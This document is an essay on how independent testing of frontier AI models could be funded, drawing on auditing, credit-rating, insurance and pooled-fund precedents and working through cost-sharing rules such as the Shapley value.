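Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four testers seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the testers, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

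Interviews also reveal less if staff are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had breached its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

METR's financial independence hasn't given it unlimited access at OpenAI. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they considered less reliable than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's new assessment is narrower in scope than METR had proposed.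 The assessment will cover OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards.

Who pays the other three testers is less clear. OpenAI's general policy is to offer all of them payment, so it probably pays at least some. Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role is the closest to ordinary contract work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Whoever pays for it, most of this work will be closer to private testing than to an independent test. Goodfire does seem to value remaining a separate company, since it reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

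### Living on donations

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses donations that come from employees of frontier AI companies or are made at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

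If a company withdrew METR's free computing credits, donors could pay for some of the computing. But donors couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, so METR's dependence on developers for access matters more than its dependence on their credits.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both can be right, because METR's rule on donations covers AI companies' employees but not their investors, such as Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. Donors who work for an investor have far less influence over METR than a paying client would, because METR has many donors and none of them can hire a different tester for the next model. Donations could also bias findings toward overstating the risk, if donors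 give because they think AI is dangerous and a reassuring report would make their cause look less urgent.

Raising donations also takes time. In 2024, Apollo Research was still looking for long-term commitments of $1 million or more a year and said that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). By January 2026, it had decided that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work, so it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, while philanthropy continues to support its governance and some of its research.

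As precautions, Apollo has set aside board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders, and Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. However, Apollo's monitoring business gives priority to companies that lead in developing or using AI agents. If a developer that Apollo tests also bought its monitoring tools, Apollo as a whole would have a conflict of interest, which excusing individual employees wouldn't solve.

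### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on hiring testers concerns factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The regulator licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and directly paid its own. Several American proposals would similarly license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay these organizations.

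Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator for two years, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
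- Independent technicians measured a random sample of the same chimneys again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if these re-checks confirmed their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Suspiciously, many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

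Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

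The experiment can't show how much of this effect came from payment, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks all began together, and any one of them might have caused most of it. An auditor who expects a re-check has a reason to be honest whoever pays. Only the reward for accuracy started separately, and reports became more accurate after it began, which suggests that the terms of payment matter. But rewarding accuracy is different from having someone other than the plant pay, and auditors may also have improved in the second year because they had seen that the re-checks really happened.

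Re-checks would be harder for AI. A technician can put a second probe into the same chimney and compare the readings, while two competent AI testers may disagree because they used different methods. Reported flaws are usually easy to confirm, but checking a clean report is much harder because someone has to repeat the search. Re-checks should therefore work best for tests with fixed questions and complete logs, and worst for open-ended tests such as METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems.

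### Bond ratings and car inspections

Credit ratings provide better evidence on the effect of payment itself. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the bond was riskier.

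Both agencies rated the same bonds, so issuers choosing the more lenient agency can't easily explain the result. The pattern is what one would expect if who paid an agency affected its judgement, though the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong.

Ratings of complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis were too generous. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans or bonds. A leading agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger part of the security than its main model justified. The securities for which the agency exceeded the model's result by the most later suffered the worst downgrades. On average, the AAA portions had only enough protection against losses to justify a BBB rating, several grades lower.

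Rating agencies also seem to have been more lenient with issuers that gave them repeat business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) studied mortgage-backed securities from the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Securities from large issuers later lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. Investors had demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities from the start, apparently because they suspected that the agencies favored their biggest clients. The problem would be worse in AI testing, since a handful of developers would provide most of the work.

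Competition between testers may not help if the client chooses the tester. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Drivers chose and paid the garages that tested their cars. Garages with more local competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

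These findings are a reason not to license many AI testers and let developers choose among them, even though adding certifiers does no harm in Haupt and colleagues' model of honest certification.

A competitor that is funded differently can have the opposite effect. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began covering the same companies. Keeping a donor-funded tester such as METR inside Anthropic could similarly improve Accenture's work, because Accenture would be embarrassed to miss something that METR found.

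### When a regulator picks and the firm pays

In Britain's skilled-person reviews, a firm can be made to pay for a reviewer it didn't choose. The Financial Conduct Authority sets the scope of the review. In most cases the firm hires the reviewer with the regulator's approval, but since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint the reviewer itself and charge the firm.

When the regulator appoints the tester, the developer can't look for a lenient one or reward leniency with next year's contract, so it matters much less who pays the fee. In the example with ten testers, if the regulator picked one at random, the unsafe system's chance of passing would fall from 82% to 16%, even though the developer would still pay.

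Reviewers may then want to please the regulator instead, since it controls their future work. A regulator that doesn't pay also has little reason to keep a review short, and a reviewer who charges by the hour has even less. A scheme for AI could limit both problems by publishing a scale of fees and letting developers challenge the bill but not the findings.

Having a regulator appoint the tester doesn't guarantee that the findings will be published either. After a skilled person examined how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses, the Financial Conduct Authority at first published only a summary. A parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018.

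There appears to be no study of whether reviewers appointed by the regulator are stricter than those hired by firms. The case for the British rule therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Gujarat offers some support, since taking the choice away from plants was part of a package of changes that worked there. A pooled fund could also choose testers, so a regulator would not have to.

### Letting insurers commission the tests

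AI Frontiers proposes that the law should require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the risk, and developers would pay for the assessment through their premiums. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, whereas a tester that passes a dangerous system risks its reputation. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie describe the association as the beginning of TÜV, Germany's system of independent safety inspection.

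Compulsory insurance could solve the bankruptcy problem from the previous section, where a developer that could pay only $35 million of a possible $100 million in damages chose not to test. Suppose the developer must insure the full $100 million, and the insurer charges $10 million for an untested system but almost nothing for one that the developer has tested and, if necessary, repaired. Testing and repairs, which cost $4 million on average, would then save the developer almost $10 million in premiums.

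Insurance encourages testing only if the insurer can see whether the developer tested. If the insurer can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by testing. A developer rich enough to pay the full damages itself would have tested without insurance, so insuring it would then remove its incentive to test.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of professional firms, such as radiology practices, that promise to pay when they fail to catch an AI system's mistakes. The promise can signal that a firm is competent, because competent firms expect to pay less often. Extra insurance strengthens this signal only to the extent that the insurer audits the firm. Leaving aside the insurer's profit margin, suppose a firm has $50 million of its own capital and its insurer can cover $200 million. If the insurer never audits,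 the signal is no stronger than it would be without the insurance. If audits reveal the firm's true quality a quarter of the time, the signal is as strong as if the firm had $100 million of its own. In the model, passing more of the risk to an insurer also weakens a firm's incentive to stay competent, and monitoring removes part of this effect. The model is theoretical and doesn't cover AI developers, but the same reasoning should apply to them.

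Insurers also need to cover large losses before they gain from paying for testing. Bauer notes that policies written specifically for AI liability in 2025 and 2026 had limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Take the earlier $2 million test that makes a $500 million accident one percentage point less likely. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million would save only $0.5 million on average. The insurer would gain from paying for the test only if its limit were above $200 million and the law made the developer compensate outsiders. An insurer with a lower limit would do better to raise its premium or exclude AI altogether. Some general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026.

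Developers could still choose the insurer with the least demanding tests. That insurer would eventually lose money on bad risks, but serious accidents are rare enough that it might collect premiums for years first. An insurer also has little reason to publish its test results, because rivals could use them to undercut its prices. A law that relied on insurers would therefore have to set minimum standards for their tests and require them to report dangerous findings.

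## Pooling the cost among developers and dividing the bill

In a pooled fund, several developers pay and a third party hires the testers. This takes the choice of tester away from developers without depending on insurers, and it lets developers share secure facilities and test methods that each would otherwise have to buy. However, someone has to set each developer's share of the bill, and in a voluntary fund, a developer that dislikes its share can leave and test privately. The others may then have to pay more.

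### From the developer's fee to the tester's pay

Kalkar and colleagues have set out a detailed design for a compulsory fund. Developers would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much testing they are likely to need. An administrator would collect the money. The administrator would be part of the public body that licenses testers but governed separately, and neither developers nor testers would have a say in running it. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees.

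The administrator would split the money between five accounts:

- Most obviously, it would pay for the tests themselves.
- A protected reserve would cover repeat tests and responses to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original tester could veto this work.
- Grants would support shared methods, training and new testers.
- A fourth account would pay for public reports that combine findings from many tests.
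- The last would cover administration, security, audits and appeals.

When a model needs a test, licensed testers would bid by submitting a plan. The administrator would first check each plan for technical quality, security and expertise, then compare prices only among those that passed. An independent committee would oversee the assignments, and work could rotate if several testers qualified. A developer could object that a tester had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

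The tester would be paid in stages. On a $600,000 test, for example, it might get $200,000 after collecting its data, $200,000 after delivering evidence that others can inspect, and $200,000 after submitting its final assessment. To be paid, it would have to use qualified people and either follow its plan or justify any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so the administrator wouldn't need to see the findings.

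Under this design, the tester's fee doesn't depend on the result, and the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to expect more honest reports from testers that a third party assigns and pays. However, a tester that followed a mediocre plan would still collect its whole fee. The licensing body would have to notice the poor work in its quality reviews, which would affect the tester's future assignments. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design don't exist yet or have no mandate to do this work.

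### Voluntary funds

Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund would also choose and pay the testers, but developers would join voluntarily. An independent nonprofit would run it with input from industry and civil society, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would allow companies only technical input. The fund would rotate testers after a set period with the same developer. Testers could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. It is unclear how well sanctions would work against a company that can leave the fund.

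Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The proposed fund would be much larger, raising $40 million a year even if only four companies each paid the lowest suggested contribution.

The AI Safety Fund has mostly supported research. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that had received over $5 million in total. The average grant was around $450,000, about the price of one level 1 audit. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, all of which have since arranged to work inside developers or test their models. The fund also paid for reusable tests, such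 as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a test of whether AI could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

These grants are good evidence that rival developers can jointly pay for shared methods, but much weaker evidence that they would keep paying into a fund that examined their own models and published bad results.

The fund has also lost its independent administrator. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cited this arrangement as a precedent. But Meridian had announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own association, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects. A larger fund would need a rule that names a successor if its administrator closes, so that control doesn't pass to the companies by default.

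### Free-riding

Shared test methods are useful to developers that didn't pay for them. Suppose each $1 million that a fund spends on methods is worth $200,000 to each of ten developers. If each developer contributes $1 million, each gets $2 million of benefit, for a net gain of $1 million. But a developer that withdraws pays nothing and still gets $1.8 million of benefit from the other nine contributions, which economists call free-riding. If all ten do this, there is no fund and each misses out on the $1 million net gain.

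The fund can reduce free-riding by refusing to test the models of developers that don't pay, or by denying those developers access to its secure facilities. It can't easily stop them from using its published methods, or from benefiting when testing increases public trust in AI. A voluntary fund should therefore find it easier to sell certificates and access to facilities than to raise money for open research.

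Conditional pledges can also help. If each of the ten developers promises to pay only if the other nine do, a developer that refuses stops the project and loses its own $1 million gain. However, this gives every developer a veto. Starting the fund once eight have signed prevents a single refusal from stopping the project, but it lets two developers benefit without paying.

### Rules for dividing the bill

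Suppose three developers, A, B and C, need secure facilities for independent tests. A needs basic facilities that cost $2 million, B needs better ones that cost $5 million, and C needs the best, which cost $9 million. C's facilities would serve all three at no extra cost. Separate facilities would cost $16 million in total, so sharing saves $7 million, but the developers still have to divide the $9 million bill.

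The simplest rule is to split the bill equally. If developers A, B and C share testing facilities that cost $9 million, each pays $3 million, but A leaves because it can build its own for $2 million. B and C then pay $4.5 million each, and B stays because its own facilities would cost $5 million.

Basing each developer's share on its revenue takes account of what it can afford, but works badly when a developer's revenue has little to do with how much testing its models need. A company that earned $10 billion from simple, low-risk models could be paying to test a smaller rival's dangerous ones.

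Shares based on the computing used for training may reflect danger better, since larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. A formula based on computing would then undercharge efficient developers.

A fund can also charge for each test, but this discourages testing once the facilities exist. If three developers run 12 tests a year between them, a charge of $750,000 per test covers the $9 million. A developer that wanted one more test would pay $750,000 to use facilities that might otherwise stand empty. The fund would do better to recover the fixed cost through an annual fee and charge developers only for the extra work and computing each test requires.

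The Shapley value divides the bill according to how much each developer adds to the cost. Suppose the developers join one at a time and each pays for whatever the earlier ones haven't already built. Each developer's share is its average payment over all possible orders of joining.

The three developers can come in six orders. A pays $2 million if it comes first, which happens in two of them, and otherwise pays nothing because suitable facilities already exist, so its average is $0.67 million. B pays $5 million if it comes first, $3 million if only A has come before it, and nothing if it comes after C, for an average of $2.17 million. C pays $6.17 million on average.

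In this example, a simpler calculation gives the same answer. All three developers split the first $2 million, B and C split the next $3 million, and C alone pays the last $4 million. Airports can divide the cost of a runway the same way, with operators of small aircraft helping to pay only for the length their planes need.

The table compares the five rules, assuming that the three developers earn $0.5 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion, account for 10%, 30% and 60% of training compute, and run two, four and six tests, respectively.

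| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.00 million | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
| Revenue | $0.36 million | $1.44 million | $7.20 million |
| Computing | $0.90 million | $2.70 million | $5.40 million |
| Charge per test | $1.50 million | $3.00 million | $4.50 million |
| Shapley value | $0.67 million | $2.17 million | $6.17 million |

### The core

Economists call a division stable, or in the core, if no developer or group of developers would do better by leaving. In the example, this means that A pays at most $2 million, and A and B together pay at most $5 million. C can pay anything from $4 million to the full $9 million, because it needs the best facilities whether or not the others join.

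A division of the bill has to be checked for groups of developers as well as for each developer alone. Suppose A pays $2 million, B pays $4 million and C pays $3 million. Nobody pays more than its own facilities would cost, but A and B pay $6 million between them and could build shared facilities for $5 million, so they would both leave the pool.

Every division in the table except equal shares is in the core. The Shapley value is always in the core when, as here, the best facility can serve every developer. But this result assumes that a developer that leaves the fund still wants the same kind of test.

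### When private tests are cheaper

Suppose A can test privately for $0.5 million and places no value on independence. Its Shapley share is $0.67 million, so it leaves the pool. B and C then split the first $5 million of the cost, and B's share rises from $2.17 million to $2.5 million. If B can test privately for $2.3 million, it also leaves, even though it would have stayed if A had. That leaves C with the full $9 million cost.

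The pool collapses because A's share was $0.17 million too high. C's bill then rises by $2.83 million, so C would gain by paying the $0.17 million on A's behalf. The core still exists when private tests are available, and it contains every division in which A pays at most $0.5 million, B pays at most $2.3 million and C pays the rest, which is at least $6.2 million. The revenue shares in the table happen to meet these limits, but the original Shapley shares don't.

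The fund could instead recalculate the Shapley value using the cost of private tests for A and B. Their shares would fall to $0.25 million and $1.15 million, and C's would rise to $7.6 million. All three would stay, but this method rewards A and B for not caring about independence and gives every developer a reason to claim that its private tests are cheaper than they are.

No division of the bill keeps all three developers in the fund if C can also test privately at a low enough cost. Suppose C could do so for $4 million. Private testing would then cost the three a total of $6.8 million, $2.2 million less than the shared facilities, so any division would charge at least one developer more than it would spend on private testing. Someone outside the fund would have to change the terms, and there are three main ways to do so.

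If C has no private option, the cheapest subsidy gives A $0.17 million, which lowers its share to $0.5 million, and B then stays without help. But this rewards A for threatening to leave, and other developers may do the same. A $0.5 million subsidy for the basic facilities, which all three use, would lower A's share by the same amount without singling it out. Doing this by cutting everyone's bill by the same percentage would cost $2.25 million, most of which would go to C.

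If the law requires independent tests, A can no longer rely on its private one. Its cheapest alternative is to build its own facilities for $2 million, so the original Shapley shares are stable again. Equal shares would still drive A out of the pool, although it would now get its independent test elsewhere. If the law also required every developer to pay into the fund, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, no developer could leave, even if the bill were divided unfairly. Because developers could no longer object to a bad formula by leaving, an outside body would need to approve the fund's fees.

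If a certificate earned A $0.2 million more than a private report would, A would accept a share of the bill of up to $0.7 million and stay in the pool. B would then stay too. Large customers could make certificates more valuable by asking for them when they buy, and a small increase would be enough to keep A in. This would do little about dangers that customers don't pay to avoid.

### How existing schemes make companies pay

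Publicly traded American companies must help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises their auditors. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each company pays in proportion to its average market value in the previous year. Payment is due within 30 days, and late payers owe interest at 6% a year. With a few exceptions, an auditor may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue. A company can dispute its share within 60 days.

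An AI law could similarly bar testers from issuing certificates to developers that haven't paid. This would push developers to pay only if they needed the certificates, as listed companies need audited accounts.

The PCAOB's fee funds the supervision of auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The fee is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from an industry, but it is not evidence that assigning testers from a central fund works.

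Compulsory fees also leave the fund dependent on politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve the PCAOB's budget and fee every year, and the fee can't exceed the PCAOB's recoverable expenses, as the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains. The total fee fell from $375.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the fee functions as a tax. Rules for automatic federal spending cuts also made the PCAOB hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, although the money came from companies.

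The International Accord, an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions, shows what a fund can achieve without a law. It pays for safety inspections in garment factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Brands join by choice, but the agreement is legally binding once they sign. It runs for three-year terms and renews automatically unless one side gives 90 days' notice, according to the International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026). A brand therefore can't easily leave just after an embarrassing inspection. The International Accord reports that about 300 brands have signed and that they buy from more than 2,000 factories.

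The Accord also discourages partial membership. A brand may sign up for only one of the two countries, but its fee for the central office depends on its purchases from both. An AI fund could likewise base a developer's fee on all its models, even if the developer submitted only some of them for testing.

Some companies have stayed out. Just Style reported that the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, had criticised IKEA and Decathlon for not signing and for relying on less rigorous audits. The campaign is not neutral in this dispute, but the problem it describes is the same as the one with A's $0.5 million private test.

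The Accord differs from most proposals for AI because the brands that pay are customers of the inspected factories. Brands can threaten to stop buying from a factory that doesn't make repairs. This gives them leverage that a fund run by the factories would lack. The closest equivalent for AI would be a fund supported by large customers, such as banks and hospitals, that agreed to buy only from certified developers. A binding agreement would stop each customer from waiting for the others to pay.

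### Small developers

A fund can excuse small developers from paying without losing much money. The PCAOB does not charge ordinary companies with a market value of $75 million or less. When it sent its first invoices in 2003, nearly 62% of the companies and investment funds on its list owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 owed about 87% of the total, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost*.

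Fees that rise with a company's size can still take a larger share of a small company's spending. The lowest fee in the International Accord's *2026 Pakistan Accord Annual Signatory Fees Year 1* (2025) is $2,750 and the highest is $203,500. A brand that buys $1 million of goods from three factories pays $5,500, or 0.55% of its purchases. One that buys $300 million from 20 factories pays $181,500, or about 0.06%. Some of this difference is reasonable, because even a small member creates some fixed costs. But when the cheapest audit costs $300,000, an AI fund that set its minimum fee at that level could put small developers out of business.

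Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers from testing. Its proposed rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small developer could still build a dangerous model, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. A pooled fund can test a small developer's model while charging the developer little or nothing.

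The fee should also rise gradually above any threshold. Suppose developers with more than $500 million in revenue pay 0.5% of all their revenue. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million goes from owing nothing to owing about $2.5 million. If the 0.5% applies only to revenue above $500 million, it owes $5,000.

When one developer gets a discount, someone else has to cover it. If A pays nothing in the worked example and the fund splits A's $0.67 million evenly between B and C, B's share rises to $2.5 million. That is more than the $2.3 million B would pay to test privately, so B leaves. If C covers the whole discount instead, it pays $6.83 million and everyone stays. A voluntary fund should therefore pass the cost of exemptions to the developers with the most to lose if the fund collapses. These may not be the next largest developers.

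### New entrants

A new member can make a pool more stable. Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins with the same needs as B. All four now split the first $2 million, three split the next $3 million, and C still pays the last $4 million alone. A's share falls to $0.5 million, the same as the cost of its private option. B and D pay $1.5 million each, and C pays $5.5 million. The original members all save money, so they have a financial reason to admit a competitor.

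Charging developers that join later is harder. If D can join later and use the facilities for free, every developer has a reason to wait for someone else to build them. If D has to reimburse the founders for everything at once, the entry fee could keep it out of the market. One solution is to spread the cost over the life of the facilities. If they last three years, the fund can charge $3 million a year and divide each year's bill among that year's members. A developer that joins in the second year then helps pay for two of the three years.

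Basing fees on the previous year's size, as the PCAOB does, also favours fast-growing newcomers. A developer whose revenue tripled to $1.5 billion would pay for a year as if it were still a $500 million company. The discount is small and temporary, and using the previous year's figures lets the fund rely on finished accounts instead of forecasts.

Established testers have methods, staff and secure facilities, so they would probably win most of a fund's early contracts. The grants in Kalkar and colleagues' design could help new testers reach the required standard. Otherwise, the fund would come to depend on one set of testers, just as developers had depended on another.

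### When one payer dominates

The largest payer can influence a fund without having a vote. C pays 69% of the bill under the Shapley value and 80% under the revenue rule. If C left, A and B would still need $5 million of facilities, and their shares would be $1 million and $4 million. Both shares are well above the cost of their private tests, so the pool would collapse. Everyone involved would know this, so C could put pressure on the fund by complaining about a tester.

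Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, is an extreme case because Meta is the only payer. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back money it has already given. The trust holds the contracts with board members, and Meta can't dismiss them. Kalkar and colleagues report that the trust began with $130 million.

These protections don't cover future payments. In 2024, Meta promised the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. In May, the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028.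 MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that the new funding was $13 million.

These reports contain no evidence that Meta made the cuts to punish the board for its decisions, and Meta was also reducing costs elsewhere. The board is still in a weak position, because it has to negotiate its survival with the company it criticises. A trust for AI testing would be safer if developers paid several years' contributions at the start, and safer still if the law required them to replenish it.

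The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies the effects of air pollution, spreads the cost more widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry typically provide balanced funding, and HEI lists 24 vehicle and engine companies among its sponsors. Separate expert committees oversee the research and review the results, so the people who commission a study don't also judge it. AI has far fewer large developers, so a shared fund would dilute each one's influence less.

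Balanced funding can also become unbalanced. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for HEI's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to HEI (2025). Industry's share of these two sources rose from 55% to 70%. The EPA's total payments to HEI increased because its contracts for energy research more than doubled, but HEI couldn't necessarily spend that money on the same work. HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received that year by drawing on its reserves. An AI fund with a reserve equal to its largest member's annual contribution could keep testing for a year after losing that member.

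A cap on contributions would limit a large developer's influence more directly, but it would shift cost to others. If no developer may pay more than half the bill, C pays $4.5 million. A and B together will pay no more than the $2.8 million their private tests cost. The public or a donor would have to cover the remaining $1.7 million. Keeping payers out of decisions about testers is cheaper, but it works well only if the payers can't stop paying.

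### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, including those developers might make in running a pooled fund. If developers jointly decide what to pay testers, they may act as a buyers' cartel and push fees below what good testing costs. They could also set requirements that suit large companies and exclude small ones, or delay a rival's release by putting its model at the back of the testing queue.

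Koivula and Tlaie argue that these concerns are smaller if an independent nonprofit runs the fund. The administrator, rather than the members, would negotiate with testers and set the schedule. The AI Safety Fund lost this separation when the Forum took over, but it awards research grants, which raise fewer problems than deciding when a rival can release its model. A compulsory fund should face less legal risk, because developers have little left to agree on if a law sets the fees and a public body appoints the administrator.

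The administrator also needs confidential information to calculate the bill, such as each developer's AI revenue, computing and release plans. The PCAOB mostly avoids this by using published share prices, but that approach would suit AI badly because Google's parent company, for example, would pay on the value of its search and advertising businesses as well as its AI.

Publishing a developer's fee can reveal confidential spending. If developers pay exactly 0.05% of their AI capital spending, a rival can multiply the fee by 2,000 to find out what they spent. Broad fee bands like the Accord's would reveal much less. For example, a top-band fee for Pakistan would show only that the brand buys at least $300 million of goods there.

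## Deciding how much the public should pay

Governments already test AI models at public expense, and they could also help developers pay for outside tests. How much they should spend depends on what the money adds beyond the testing developers would have paid for themselves.

### The case for public money

The usual argument for public funding, that test results are a public good, applies only to published results. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes some of its work but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Private findings can still protect outsiders if developers fix the flaws, but the taxpayer is then paying for a service to the developer.

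Some tests also need knowledge that only governments have. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical and biological weapons, and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate. This is a strong reason for a public body to run those tests, but a weaker reason for taxpayers to fund them, since a government can charge the developer for the work.

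Finally, a free test should attract more developers. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all let the US government test their models before release, though no law requires it. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* suggests the companies cooperate partly to avoid legislation, so the low price may not be their main reason.

### Working out the subsidy

In the score model, only developers with scores above t = 2F/b submit to a test, where F is its total cost to them in millions of dollars and b is what customers pay for each point of safety. For 90% of developers to submit, the cut-off must be 10. If b = 0.25, F must be $1.25 million. If the test costs $5 million and developers have no other costs, the public has to pay the remaining $3.75 million.

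The table shows what different subsidies would achieve among 100 developers.

| Fee | Subsidy per test | Developers tested | Total subsidy | Subsidy per additional test | Extra testing per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 60 | None | – | – |
| $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 80 | $200 million | $10 million | $0.50 |
| $1.25 million | $3.75 million | 90 | $337.5 million | $11.25 million | $0.44 |
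| Free | $5 million | 100 | $500 million | $12.5 million | $0.40 |

At a fee of $1.25 million, two-thirds of the subsidy goes to the 60 developers that would have paid full price. A regulator most wants to reach the other 30, because their systems score between 10 and 40.

Each extra test uses only $5 million of staff and computing, and the rest of the subsidy is a transfer to developers. In this model, society gains if each extra test saves outsiders more than $5 million, ignoring the cost of raising taxes. A finance ministry with other uses for the money might want each one to save at least $11.25 million.

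A subsidy works badly when delay is the main cost of testing. For developers with $10 billion in revenue, a week's delay costs about $9.6 million each, so only 23% of them would accept even a free test. To reach 90%, the public would have to pay for the test and give each developer another $8.35 million. Hiring enough testers to avoid the delay would almost certainly be cheaper.

### Paying only for additional tests

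Public money that replaces private spending adds no testing. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI, and the model could be wrong in either direction. Developers would probably keep paying for their private tests because they need them anyway. But they might cancel a contract with an outside tester if a government offered a similar test for free.

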